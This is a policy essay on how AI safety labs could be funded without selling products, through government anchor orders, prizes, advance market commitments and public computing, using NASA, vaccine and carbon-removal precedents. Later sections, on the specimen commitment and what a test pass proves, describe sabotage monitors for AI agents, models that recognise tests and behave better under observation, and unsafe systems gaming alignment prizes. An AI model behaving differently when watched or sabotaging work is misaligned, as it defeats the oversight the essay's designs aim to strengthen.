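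A government also has little reason to rely on one lab. NASA chose two cargo companies so that the space station would not depend on either. The military went further and wanted a second manufacturer for each circuit design, which spread know-how between companies. A safety lab might not want to teach a rival to build its most capable model. A lab that sold only to the government would also be an expensive choice, because it would have to charge that one customer for all its research, while OpenAI and Google can spread their research costs over all their customers.

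### The order a lab would need

The order has to cover the cost of delivering the service as well as the research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent up to 19 cents of each dollar of revenue on the computing that served its customers. If a government order also cost 19 cents per dollar to fulfil, it would have to be worth $37 billion a year to leave $30 billion for research. Leaving $20 billion to $40 billion for research would take an order of $25 billion to $49 billion a year. None of these figures includes profit or interest on loans.

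The defence budget is the most relevant comparison, since it already pays for most federal AI contracts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its spending bill, supplies the three defence items below:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New multi-year contracts for nine types of missile and rocket | $40.6 billion |
| **Order needed by one frontier lab** | **$37 billion a year** |
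| Air and missile defence | $35.6 billion |
| F-35 fighters, including upgrades and upkeep | $11.1 billion |
| All federal AI obligations in 2026 | $7.2 billion |

The order would take up 3.4% of the bill's $1,073 billion. The missile contracts are similar in size and purpose, because the committee wants them to make manufacturers expand production. Congress is evidently willing to consider anchor orders this large, at least after a war has depleted weapons stocks and when no private buyer would pay for the factories.

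Lenders would still have reason to doubt a promise of $37 billion every year. *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the administration asked for $1.5 trillion for defence in 2027, but by late October officials were planning for about $1.1 trillion. The difference is more than ten times the lab's order. In early December the whole federal government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on the 11th. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the military spent all of fiscal 2025 under stopgap funding, for the first time in its history.

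### Ordering safety itself

The proposal makes more sense if the government orders something that private customers won't pay enough for. One possibility is a high-assurance model, which might be slower or less capable but whose developer can give strong evidence that it stays within set limits. An agency might want one to help run a power grid. Ordinary chatbots would be a poor substitute, so the government could again be the main buyer, as it was for circuits in 1962. Anchor customers can change what a supplier builds. SpaceX had planned to build a smaller rocket next, the Falcon 5, but built the Falcon 9 instead because of NASA's cargo needs.

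The Pentagon tried something similar with chips in 1979. Commercial manufacturers had lost interest in military chips, which had to survive heat and radiation and sold in small, unpredictable quantities. The military's share of the semiconductor market had fallen too far for it to make manufacturers meet its needs. The Pentagon therefore started a programme to develop very fast military chips, and the programme's cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. The first chips met their performance goals, but by 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving them. The managers of other weapons programmes did not want to risk using expensive, untried parts. Intel had refused to join the programme and was about to release an advanced chip for ordinary customers. Slomovic was writing before the programme ended, so more weapons programmes may have adopted the chips later.

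An agency that ordered a high-assurance model could run into the same trouble if it paid for development without committing anyone to use the result. Checking delivery would also be harder than it was for NASA, which could see whether a capsule had reached the station.

Safety services are easier to specify and check. A government could order 20 evaluations of frontier models a year at $5 million each, and plant flaws in some of the models to see whether the lab found them. That would cost $100 million a year, about 0.01% of the Senate's defence bill, and support 200 people at $500,000 each. The income would count as non-product revenue, and the lab could do the work without training a frontier model.

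A government that wants a high-assurance frontier model would probably do better to pay an existing developer for the extra safety work. Doubling Anthropic's safety computing, for example, would cost less than a twentieth of the order a separate lab would need. The separate lab is worth the difference only if the government believes that companies with products can't be trusted to do this work, however much it pays them.

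### Would the lab stay out of products?

One aim of NASA's cargo programme was to create a market that included private buyers, and the programme's legal basis depended on that aim. When Rocketplane Kistler protested that NASA should have used an ordinary procurement contract, the government's auditors rejected the complaint because the programme's main purpose was to develop a commercial market. NASA also chose Orbital partly because its rocket would suit other buyers. By the end of 2012, SpaceX had both commercial and military customers for Falcon 9, and it now sells internet access to households through its Starlink satellites.

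Circuit makers moved into private markets even faster. Government purchases grew nearly thirtyfold between 1962 and 1968, but by 1968 private customers were buying most of the output.

Private co-investment makes this hard to avoid. George French, the owner of Rocketplane Kistler, said hedge funds wanted a 15% return from the company. If a government paid 47% of a frontier lab's research costs, the same share NASA paid for SpaceX's development work, investors would have to supply about $16 billion a year, and they would expect the lab to sell to more than one customer. The government could forbid outside sales, but it would then have to cover all the costs itself, and the lab would depend on it completely.

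A lab that only tested models would need far less outside money and would have no model of its own to sell. It could still become more commercial by selling its tests to the companies whose models it checked for the government.

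## Can prizes pay for frontier research?

A government that places an anchor order has to choose its supplier before anyone knows whether the supplier can deliver. An inducement prize avoids that choice, because the sponsor pays whoever reaches the stated goal first. But entrants bear the risk of failure, so the prize has to be much larger than the cost of one attempt. Investors who put $10 billion into a three-year attempt with a 30% chance of winning would need a prize of about $51 billion. Prizes for AI safety have mostly paid $5,000 to $20,000 each.

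### What the sponsor has to know

In *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983), Brian Wright compared prizes with patents and research contracts. Gallini and Scotchmer, in *Intellectual Property* (2002), credit him with the first formal analysis of how the choice among them should depend on what the sponsor and the inventors each know.

A sponsor that offers a research contract has to judge who can do the work and what it should cost. With a prize, it has to know what the result is worth and be able to recognise it, but entrants choose the method and the team. A patent requires even less of the government, because inventors decide what people will pay for. But patent holders can charge high prices, which limits how many people use their inventions. That would be a serious drawback for a safety method that every developer ought to adopt.

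Prizes therefore suit a sponsor that can describe its goal precisely but doesn't know how to reach it. They are less good at getting the right team to do the work. Gallini and Scotchmer find that a simple prize works well when only one firm is qualified. When several are qualified, a simple prize doesn't ensure that the most efficient one enters or that it invests at the right speed. They propose a mixture of fixed payments and prizes tailored to each firm. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, also favour a mixture, one that rewards the innovator mainly with a contract to put the idea into practice, supplemented by cash.

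Entrants also have to trust the sponsor. *Prizes vs Patents*, an online summary of this research, lists Wright among the economists who warned that a sponsor might offer too little once the invention exists. A legislature could promise $51 billion and then find reasons not to pay. It could reassure entrants by setting the money aside in advance and letting a court enforce the rules.

### The break-even prize

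Suppose an entrant spends C now and has a chance p of winning a prize P after t years. Its investors could earn a return of r a year elsewhere, so by then they want C(1 + r)^t back. On average the entrant receives p × P, so it breaks even only if

P ≥ C(1 + r)^t / p

If C is $10 billion, t is three years and r is 15%, the investors need $15.2 billion back on average. With a 30% chance of winning, that requires a prize of $50.7 billion. The same calculation applies to drug development. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) cites an industry estimate that fewer than one in five drug projects succeeds, so the reward for a success has to be at least five times the average cost of an attempt.

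The chance of losing matters more here than the wait. Even if investors wanted a return of only 5% a year, the prize would have to be about $39 billion.

A frontier lab without customers would need far more. If it spent $30 billion at the start of each of three years, with the same odds and a 15% return, the prize would have to be about $400 billion, more than a third of the Senate's defence bill for 2027.

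A prize is also an expensive way to buy research. In the $10 billion example, the government would pay $15.2 billion on average for work that a contract could buy for $10 billion. The extra $5.2 billion is the investors' return on money tied up for three years. The government does save some interest by paying later, and it pays nothing if the entrant fails.

An entrant can accept a smaller prize if it gains something else from the work. If the attempt left it with technology worth $5 billion, whether or not it won, the break-even prize would fall to about $34 billion. But a lab usually has to sell something to get that value, and it may even prefer selling to winning the prize. Maurer and Scotchmer describe how John Hyatt invented celluloid in the 19th century to claim a prize for a substitute for ivory in billiard balls, but chose a patent instead when he realised that the material had many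 other uses.

### Adding entrants

Each new entrant lowers the others' chances of winning the prize. In the table's hypothetical contest, every entrant spends $10 billion and has an independent 30% chance of solving the problem within three years. If several succeed, each is equally likely to be first.

| Entrants | Total spending | Chance that anyone succeeds | Each entrant's chance of winning | Break-even prize |
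|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | 30% | 30% | $51 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | 51% | 26% | $60 billion |
| 5 | $50 billion | 83% | 17% | $91 billion |
| 10 | $100 billion | 97% | 10% | $157 billion |

Some of the extra spending is useful, since five independent attempts are much more likely to produce a solution than one. But if all five labs used the same method, they would succeed or fail together. The chance of a solution would stay at 30%, and the break-even prize would rise to about $250 billion. Frontier developers use similar methods and hire from the same small group of people, so their results would probably be strongly correlated.

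### What earlier contests cost

The best-known technology prizes were worth millions of dollars rather than billions:

| Contest | Prize money | Entrants' spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari X Prize | $10 million | More than $100 million in total | Won in 2004 |
| DARPA Grand Challenges, 2004 and 2005 | $1 million, then $2 million | Unknown; universities and sponsors paid much of it | No winner in 2004; Stanford won in 2005 |
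| Google Lunar X Prize | $30 million | About $100 million by one team, partly after the deadline | Ended in 2018 without a winner |
| DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025 | $29.5 million | Unknown; DARPA and its partners supplied some computing | Three winning teams |

The Ansari X Prize rewarded the first team to fly a person to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks, as Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011) recount in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*. The winning craft cost Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, more than $20 million, which was more than the prize paid, and the other 25 teams got nothing.

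Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, guess that the average large prize attracts two to ten times its own value in private money. Sponsors like this ratio, but it is bad for a lab with no other income, because it means the prize covers only 10–50% of what the entrants spend. Rich backers, employers and expected sales cover the rest.

DARPA's Grand Challenges were desert races for driverless vehicles. In 2004 the best entrant covered less than eight miles of a course about 140 miles long. DARPA doubled the prize for the next year's race, and five vehicles finished. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) points out that academic researchers won. Universities pay their professors whether or not they win prizes, so these researchers did not depend on the prize for their salaries.

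The Lunar X Prize offered $20 million of its $30 million to the first private team to land a robot on the Moon, drive it 500 metres and send back video. One team, SpaceIL, carried on after the deadline and crashed a lander on the Moon in 2019. Historical prizes often failed too, and Kudymowa and colleagues warn that poorly designed prizes can easily fail.

The AI Cyber Challenge is the closest example of a prize competition that a safety lab might enter. DARPA asked for AI systems that could find and repair security flaws in widely used software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the final used 48 software projects containing 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had planted. A working repair earned more points than proof that a flaw existed, and a system lost points for linking findings that didn't belong together. Seven of 42 teams advanced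 from the semifinal. Each received $2 million in prize money, plus $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial models to use in the final. The computing and credit for all seven teams came to less than $1 million, which a frontier lab without customers would spend in about 17 minutes.

According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, the finalists also had to publish their systems' code, and DARPA supported them in commercializing the systems. Publishing code would suit a safety lab, but the commercial support might push it towards the products it wanted to avoid.

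### Prizes for AI safety

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran a contest on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. An AI system that predicts what a camera will show may contain information that someone has tampered with the camera, even though the picture looks normal. ARC wanted a way to train the system to report that information.

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had published. Entrants didn't have to solve the whole problem, because a winning method could still fail in a new way. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Including 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, it paid out a total of $274,000.

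The Inverse Scaling Prize had the narrower goal of finding tasks that language models do worse on as they get larger, such as repeating a sentence with a spelling mistake without correcting it. The organisers, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, offered $250,000 but gave only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). None of the 99 entries met the standard for a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, in many cases because the entrants hadn't shown that the failure would matter in the real world.

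Entries to the AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019 and paid $60,000 in total, fell from 40 in the first round to 10 in the fourth. The prize lacked prestige and took up a lot of its organisers' time. Easier tasks have since attracted more interest. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) offered rewards for examples of AI agents misbehaving. It received 295 in five weeks and rewarded nine.

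The contests run by ARC and by McKenzie and colleagues, together with the AI Alignment Prize, paid out $389,000 in total, enough to employ one safety researcher for about nine months. The prizes attracted new ideas and people, which was ARC's stated aim, but they were too small to fund a lab.

### Writing rules for alignment

Maurer and Scotchmer argue that a prize works only if an outsider, such as a court, can verify something about the merits of the result. Anyone can see whether a car has crossed the desert, but alignment researchers don't agree on what would count as success. ARC told entrants that its rules weren't "fully precise" and that it would award prizes at its own discretion. That is acceptable for a $5,000 prize, but few investors would risk $10 billion on the judgement of a small panel.

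Precise rules can create a different risk, because an entrant may pass the test without solving the problem. In ARC's own puzzle, for example, suppose judges compare a system's answers with what people can check. A system trained to predict what a person would believe will score as well as one that reports its own information. The two systems' answers differ only when the evidence misleads the person, and in those cases it misleads the judges too.

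*Proposal for an AI Safety Prize* describes a prize for a highly capable system that shows "apparent alignment" for at least three months. An unsafe system could win by behaving well while people were watching. The proposal acknowledges this limit, describing alignment as "indicated, but not proven".

A prize for a mathematical proof would be easier to judge, since experts or a computer can check each step. But the judges would first have to agree that the theorem describes real AI systems and covers the dangers that matter.

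Hidden tests help with narrower goals. McKenzie and colleagues checked entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants couldn't choose examples that failed only on models they had seen. Even so, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on some of the tasks improved again in still larger models, though it often remained poor. The original results were correct for the models in the contest, but a sponsor that had paid billions for a safety method would lose much more if the method stopped working on the next generation of models.

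### Ways to shrink the prize

A sponsor can divide the reward into stages, much as NASA did with its payments to SpaceX. Suppose the $10 billion project consists of three one-year stages, each costing $3.3 billion. The lab has a 67% chance of passing each stage and stops if it fails one, so it has a 30% chance of passing all three. To break even, it would need either a single prize of about $32 billion at the end or three stage prizes of $5.7 billion each, $17 billion altogether. With stage prizes, the lab would have to raise only the first $3.3 billion, because each prize would more than cover the next stage.

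Stage prizes transfer some of the risk back to the government. In this example, the government has a 37% chance of paying for one or two stages and never getting the final result. It also has to choose stages that lead to the goal, which is hard when nobody knows what a solution to alignment will look like.

A lab could also sell shares in its possible winnings. In *Perfecting Patent Prizes*, Abramowicz argues for making rights to future prizes tradable, though as part of a scheme to reduce the harm from patent monopolies. Trading would give a lab cash at the start, but the prize would need to be just as large. A claim on the whole $51 billion would sell for $10 billion today, just enough to pay for the work, only if buyers believed the lab had a 30% chance of winning. If they thought the chance was 15%, they would pay $5 billion. A lab that sold the entire claim would also have little financial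 reason to win.

Free public computing is more effective, because it reduces the amount an entrant has to raise. Each dollar of computing per entrant lowers the break-even prize in the example by about $5. If the government supplied $8 billion of each entrant's $10 billion as computing, a prize of about $10 billion would be enough. But with five entrants, the government would have to supply $40 billion of computing before anyone had won. It would also have to choose who received the computing, and the main advantage of a prize is that it avoids that choice.

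### Rewards worth billions

Several people have proposed much larger prizes for safety. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests rewards of "millions or billions of dollars" for breakthroughs in fields such as interpretability, so that safety research can pay as well as making models more capable. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked which alignment result would deserve a $1 billion prize (quoted by a commenter in *If there was a millennium equivalent prize for AI alignment*). He thought funders would be excited to launch such a prize if someone designed it well.

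A $1 billion prize could support safety labs, but it would pay for only 12 days at a frontier lab. A 100-person lab that studies other companies' models, spends $50 million a year for three years and has a 30% chance of success would need a prize of about $670 million, so $1 billion could justify as many as three such labs competing.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, briefly examined the idea in 2022 and mildly favoured it, but only if the contest was done very well. It found that the main obstacle was the lack of a "Billion Dollar Question" that researchers agreed was important, solvable and possible to judge. A badly chosen question could waste people's time or encourage them to make AI more capable instead of safer.

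The organisation also roughly guessed that a moderately successful contest would attract 175,000 hours of research. With a $1 billion prize, that comes to $5,700 an hour, compared with about $250 for a researcher at a safety lab. It thought a $100 million prize might attract nearly as much work. Kudymowa and colleagues likewise found only a weak link between a prize's size and the amount of innovation, and some evidence that prestigious medals motivate people more than cash. But these findings mostly concern people who enter out of interest or for recognition, and investors in a new lab would care much more about the money.

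### What prizes fund well

Prizes are a good way to pay for short projects whose results a machine can check, especially when the entrants already have salaries. A government could, for example, plant hidden flaws in a set of AI models and reward the team whose tool found the most. It could deduct points for false alarms, keep some models secret until the final and require the winner to publish its tool.

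Suppose five teams of five people each worked on this for a year, at $2.5 million per team. If each team had a 30% chance of meeting the standard, a prize of about $17 million would let them break even. The government would pay $14.4 million on average, compared with $12.5 million for contracts with all five teams. The extra $1.9 million is a reasonable price for letting unknown teams compete and paying only if a tool works.

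The prize would count as non-product revenue, but a lab couldn't rely on winning it. A 100-person lab that assigned five staff to the contest would still need another source of income for the other 95.

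## Could an advance market commitment pay for safer AI?

A prize pays once for a result, whether or not anyone uses it. An advance market commitment pays for each unit a customer takes, so it suits a sponsor that wants a product to be widely used. Donors have used one to supply vaccines to poor countries, and Britain has used another to order £146.8 million of AI chips. A fund of about $100 million could reward a small team for a tool that catches misbehaving AI agents. But the money would arrive only after the tool worked, so someone else would have to pay for the research.

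### The hold-up problem

A company that makes vaccines for poor countries has few possible customers, mainly governments and aid agencies. Once the company has paid for a factory, it can't back out without losing that money, so a powerful buyer can push the price down towards the cost of making one more dose. Because the company can foresee this, it may never build the factory. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

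Suppose a lab could build a safety tool for $100 million, and the tool would be worth $300 million to the government, its only customer. If they bargain after the tool exists and the government keeps three quarters of the value, the lab gets $75 million and loses $25 million. The lab therefore doesn't build it, and the government goes without something worth three times its cost. This risk is much smaller for a lab with thousands of possible customers.

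Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, worked out what hold-up does to the size of a factory. Let c be the cost of making a dose, κ the cost of the factory capacity behind it, and β the share of the gains that the company wins in bargaining. If the buyer owned the company, it would add capacity until the last dose was worth only c + κ. A separate company stops when the last dose is worth

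c + κ/β

If c and κ are both $1 and β is 1/4, a buyer that owned the factory would produce every dose worth more than $2, while the separate company would produce only those worth more than $5.

### The parts of a commitment

Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments for vaccines in 2004. The sponsor sets an eligibility standard before companies invest, and promises a subsidy on each unit sold, up to a fixed quantity or a fixed total. In return, the company accepts a cap on its price after the subsidy runs out, so that buyers don't come to rely on a product they can't afford. An independent judge must decide whether a product meets the standard. Otherwise the sponsor could interpret the standard strictly after a company had spent its money and use that to demand better terms, which is the problem the commitment is meant to prevent.

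The sponsor also has to lock the money away. Kremer and colleagues show that a simple subsidy fund adds no incentive to invest if the sponsor can still spend the money on something else. But if the money is in an escrow account, the sponsor and the company can release it only by trading, so both gain from approving a useless product and sharing the proceeds. The solution is a copayment, which Kremer and colleagues call a "kill switch". A separate buyer, such as the country receiving the vaccine, has to pay a small part of the price. If the product is useless, that buyer won't pay, and the money stays in the fund.

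### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to fight pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes severe pneumonia and was then killing more than 700,000 children under five each year. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who all helped to design the scheme, describe what followed in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, launched the programme in 2009. Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Poor countries needed about 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the fund equalled the share of those doses it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in the first round, so each was entitled to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That comes to an extra $0.75 a dose over ten years, although the companies received the money on their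 early sales.

The fund covered only a small part of the total cost. Supplying 200 million doses a year at $3.50 each for ten years would cost $7 billion before any subsidy. The standard copayment was only $0.20 a dose, so aid budgets had to cover most of the rest. A government that set up a similar fund for AI would also need agencies with money to keep buying.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines, and by 2018 nearly half of the children in those countries were getting the full course. The price fell to $2.90. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 and reportedly planned to charge $2. Kremer and colleagues estimate that more than 150 million children were immunised and 700,000 lives saved.

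They do not credit all of this to the commitment, since nobody knows what would have happened without it. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. In poor countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly, 67 million fewer children would have received it. This is encouraging, but it compares only two vaccines.

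### Two complaints

Critics complain that the vaccines already existed. A version for rich countries was on sale before 2007, and versions covering the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials. Defenders reply that the fund was meant to get factories built. A finished vaccine is little use to a country that can't get enough doses, and shortages of rotavirus vaccine were more severe than shortages of these vaccines.

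This is a good defence of the vaccine programme but a poor argument for copying it in AI. A lab can copy software for almost nothing, so a safety tool needs no equivalent of a vaccine factory. Large models need computers to run, but the lab can rent them as orders come in. A safety lab would therefore need the commitment to pay for research, whereas the pilot tested whether it could pay for factories.

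Campaigners also argued that $3.50 was well above the cost of making a dose. Kremer and colleagues answer that donors had to meet the lowest price a company would accept. That price also depends on the cost of the factory and the company's fear that richer customers will demand the same discount. The US government was paying $137 a dose in 2019. Offering too little would have been far worse than overpaying, because it could have left children without the vaccine. By their calculation, an offer of $2 would have been better only if the risk of the companies refusing was below 1.5%. That assumes donors would otherwise have paid $1,638 to save a year of healthy life. If donors could have saved one for $150, the limit would have been 25%.

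The donors probably overpaid. Both companies kept supplying at $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one would probably have joined for less than $3.50. But the expert group had interviewed people in the industry and still couldn't determine production costs. A government buying AI tools would know even less about costs, and legislators would make the same complaint if the tool turned out to be cheap to build.

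### Products near completion and distant ones

The best design depends on how much research remains. When a single supplier has nearly finished its product, a fixed fund that pays a subsidy per dose gives it no incentive to build a larger factory. A company with a small factory takes longer to collect the whole fund, but the balance earns interest in the meantime, so the subsidy is worth as much as it would be to a company with a big factory. The pneumococcal programme avoided this problem by tying each company's share to the capacity it promised.

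A contract that pays only for the full agreed quantity is stronger still. Kremer and colleagues say this resembles the US government's Covid-19 deal with Pfizer, in which the government promised about $2 billion for 100 million doses once regulators authorised the vaccine. IFP's *Creating Advanced Market Commitments and Prizes for Pandemic Preparedness* (2022) describes the Covid purchases as a more flexible kind of commitment that prioritised expanding production over waiting for trial data.

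The simple fund does work for a product that still needs years of research, because a company gets no money unless it invents something. The size of the fund then matters more than the payment schedule. A distant product may even cost the sponsor less overall, because a company years from production may be as uncertain about its costs as the sponsor is. A company close to production knows its costs and can exaggerate them.

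The drawback is that the sponsor has to describe the product years in advance, so the copayment becomes more important. Nearly finished products also have a political advantage, because the companies that make them have more reason to lobby and politicians want results before they leave office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, some for quick results and some for distant goals. In AI safety, software that monitors an agent for sabotage is fairly close to ready, while a method for proving that a model has no hidden aims is much further away.

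### Carbon removal

In 2022 a group of companies started Frontier, a fund to buy $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030. It borrowed the idea from the pneumococcal programme. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) says that buyers including Google, Stripe and Anthropic have since raised the total to $1.8 billion.

Frontier has ordered far more than it has received. Frontier's *Progress* (2026) lists contracts worth $679 million for 1.84 million tons as of October 2026, an average of about $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5%, by then.

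Most of the money goes into binding contracts under which Frontier pays an agreed price only after the supplier removes the carbon. Younger companies can get research grants or sell a small amount in advance. In 2024, NULIFE, a Canadian company that turns waste into oil and stores it underground, sold its first tons in advance to Frontier's buyers. It had delivered more than half of them when Frontier (2025) announced a second contract, worth $44.2 million for 122,000 tons.

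Frontier negotiates with each supplier instead of offering one price to anyone who meets a standard. This would suit AI safety, where nobody can yet write a complete standard, but a lab couldn't count on an order until it had persuaded the fund's staff.

Whether demand will last is a bigger worry. Frontier expects governments to take over as the main buyers, and it now wants a credible path to government demand before it signs a deal. Corporate demand is concentrated. Microsoft bought roughly 90% of all carbon removal credits in 2025, according to *Reflecting on Progress*, citing data from the market tracker CDR.fyi. A commitment for AI safety that relied on a few rich developers would have the same weakness, and those developers would be buying tools to check themselves.

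### Britain's AI chips

The British government promised in 2025 to be the "first customer" for £100 million of AI chips that met set performance standards. It modelled the promise on its purchases of Covid vaccines, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector in $130M growth*. The chips are for inference, or running trained models. In June 2026 the government raised the sum to £150 million and said the chips had to outperform the best existing hardware, according to *A decisive shift to power British AI*, its announcement of a wider hardware plan.

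The UK government has now signed contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to its announcement *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Their chips will go into a national supercomputer. The government's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to possible hosts for the machine, gave early 2028 as the expected start for the first part. So far the commitment has produced orders, but the chips are still unproven in use.

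The orders also came after most of the early financing. Fractile had raised more than £500 million in November, partly from public funds, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026), which is over three times the value of all three companies' contracts combined. The state had also invested in OLIX, and a separate £120 million programme pays British companies to design and test new chips. The government is therefore an investor, research funder and customer at once. Its order may have reassured Fractile's investors, but it was too small to replace their money.

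### A specimen commitment for AI

Britain's commitment rewards faster and more efficient chips, not safer AI. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC) comes closer to safety by calling for "market-shaping policies" to help companies develop tools for overseeing and auditing AI, but it doesn't specify a purchase commitment. It cites an estimate that the market for such tools could reach $276 billion by 2030. If that is roughly right, private customers will pay for many of them, and a government should save its money for tools that companies have little reason to buy.

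A commitment to buy a monitoring tool might look like this:

| Term | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Product | Software that watches an AI agent at work and flags sabotage |
| Standard | Flags 95% of planted sabotage in a secret test, with at most one false alarm per 1,000 honest tasks |
| Quantity | 50 public agencies for five years |
| Price | $500,000 per agency per year, with $400,000 from the fund and $100,000 from the agency |
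| Fund | $100 million, held by an outside trustee |
| Later price cap | $100,000 per agency per year for ten more years |
| Judge | A panel with fixed terms and no stake in the purchase or in any AI developer |
| Deadline | The money returns to the treasury if no tool passes within six years |

A team of 25 would cost $12.5 million a year at $500,000 per person. If the team needed two years and had a 50% chance of success, and its investors wanted 15% a year, the order would have to be worth about $62 million on the day the tool passes, based on the break-even formula for prizes. The lab would receive $25 million a year and might spend $5 million of it on support. Five years of the remaining $20 million a year would be worth about $67 million on that day, slightly more than the investors would need to break even.

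That works only if one tool passes. If two passed and split the agencies between them, each lab would get about half as much and lose money on average. The sponsors of the pneumococcal programme wanted several suppliers, to keep prices down and avoid supply interruptions. But Kremer and colleagues warn that when a product is still far from being developed, sharing the fund weakens the incentive to be first.

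### Who writes the test?

The British or American government's AI testing institute could write the specification. Developers know more about how their own agents fail, but they also have products to sell. Kremer and colleagues expect companies to lobby for specifications that suit their own approach and shut out rivals. For example, a developer with its own monitor might push for a test using the kinds of sabotage that its monitor already catches. Kremer and colleagues suggest having several groups design commitments for different products and compete for the money, which would at least make it harder for one company to capture the process.

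The copayment is a further check. An agency whose agents complete 100,000 honest tasks a day could get 100 false alarms a day from a tool that had passed. If the staff learned to ignore the tool, the agency could stop paying, which would also end the subsidy.

But an agency's willingness to pay is a weak guide to safety. If a country buys a bad vaccine, its own children fall ill, whereas an agency that rejects a good AI monitor because it slows down work may never suffer from the accident the monitor would have prevented, especially if the harm falls on people outside the agency.

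### What would a pass prove?

Vaccine trials can mislead, but tests of AI have a further problem, because a model may recognise the test and behave better during it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This is most serious if the government buys a model rather than a monitor, because the product itself could recognise the test. A monitor has a milder version of the problem, since it may learn to spot sabotage that people planted but miss what an agent would do by itself.

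Even an honest model would be hard to certify. If it completed 10,000 varied tests without a serious failure, the judges could be 95% confident that its true failure rate was below about 3 in 10,000. An agency that gave it a million similar tasks a year might still see up to 300 serious failures, which could be far too many for a power grid.

The test would also become outdated, so a fixed standard could leave the government paying for obsolete software in year four. But if the government could change the standard at will, it could withhold payment from a lab that had already spent its money. A fair compromise would be to fix the 95% target and the method for choosing test agents in advance, then replace the agents each year with the most capable ones available.

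The lab would have to pass again every year to keep its income. If it had a 20% chance of failing each retest, the order would be worth about $48 million when the tool first passed, below the $62 million the lab needs. The fund would have to grow from $100 million to about $130 million to make up for that risk.

### Binding the next government

As with a large prize, a later legislature could break the promise unless the money was already set aside and a lab could sue for it. The trustee would therefore receive the $100 million at the start. A large government could do that easily, but few treasuries would set aside $30 billion for years in case someone earned it.

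Escrow can't make agencies buy the tool. An order like President Trump's against Anthropic would cut a lab off from this fund even with the money still in escrow. The government could guarantee the purchases, but then agencies would lose their power to reject a useless tool. A better safeguard would be to let states, public universities and allied governments buy through the fund too, since one president couldn't order all of them to stop.

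### Who pays until the tool works?

The 25-person team would still need $25 million before its first sale. Kremer and colleagues present commitments as a supplement to direct research funding, which the Serum Institute's vaccine received in substantial amounts. British public money for the equivalent stage in AI has so far gone to companies doing other work. A £100 million scheme that buys research and development from AI start-ups made its first awards in December 2026. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026) reports that the awards went to one company working on AI for the front line and another trying to make models cheaper to run.

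A lab that won the commitment would also have a product, even though it wasn't selling access to a model. It would have 50 customers, a support team and a test to pass every year. The $100,000 price afterwards would only just cover support, so to pay for new research the lab would have to win another commitment or start selling to companies.

If the government promised to buy a safer frontier model instead, an existing developer would probably win the contract, since its other customers already pay for most of the research. The public might well get a safer model, but the company that built it would still be selling chatbots to everyone else.

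## Can free public computing time replace money?

A lab working towards a prize or an advance market commitment needs support before it has results. Free computing time on a public supercomputer provides some of it. A typical allocation would cost between $30,000 and $500,000 to rent, and a European language-model project received one worth roughly $30 million. Time on that scale can support research on openly available models or part of the work of a lab that trains below the frontier. But a frontier lab that used Britain's most powerful public machine for a whole year would replace only about two days of its own research computing. Labs would also still need money for salaries.

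### How a lab gets time

Public supercomputer centres usually ration AI computing in GPU hours. One GPU hour is an hour's use of one GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI work. A lab applies by describing its project and the hours it needs. The centre checks whether the lab is eligible and, for larger requests, whether the science is good. If the centre approves the request, the lab gets a balance of hours and a deadline for using them. It then submits jobs to a queue, and each job starts when enough chips are free.

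Britain's programme, the AI Research Resource, has three access routes, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Gateway offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months for first tests. Rapid Access offers up to 20,000, but only to small and medium-sized organisations developing AI products, which is a problem for a lab that wants to avoid products. The Innovator route offered up to 150,000 hours over six months, but applications closed in January 2026.

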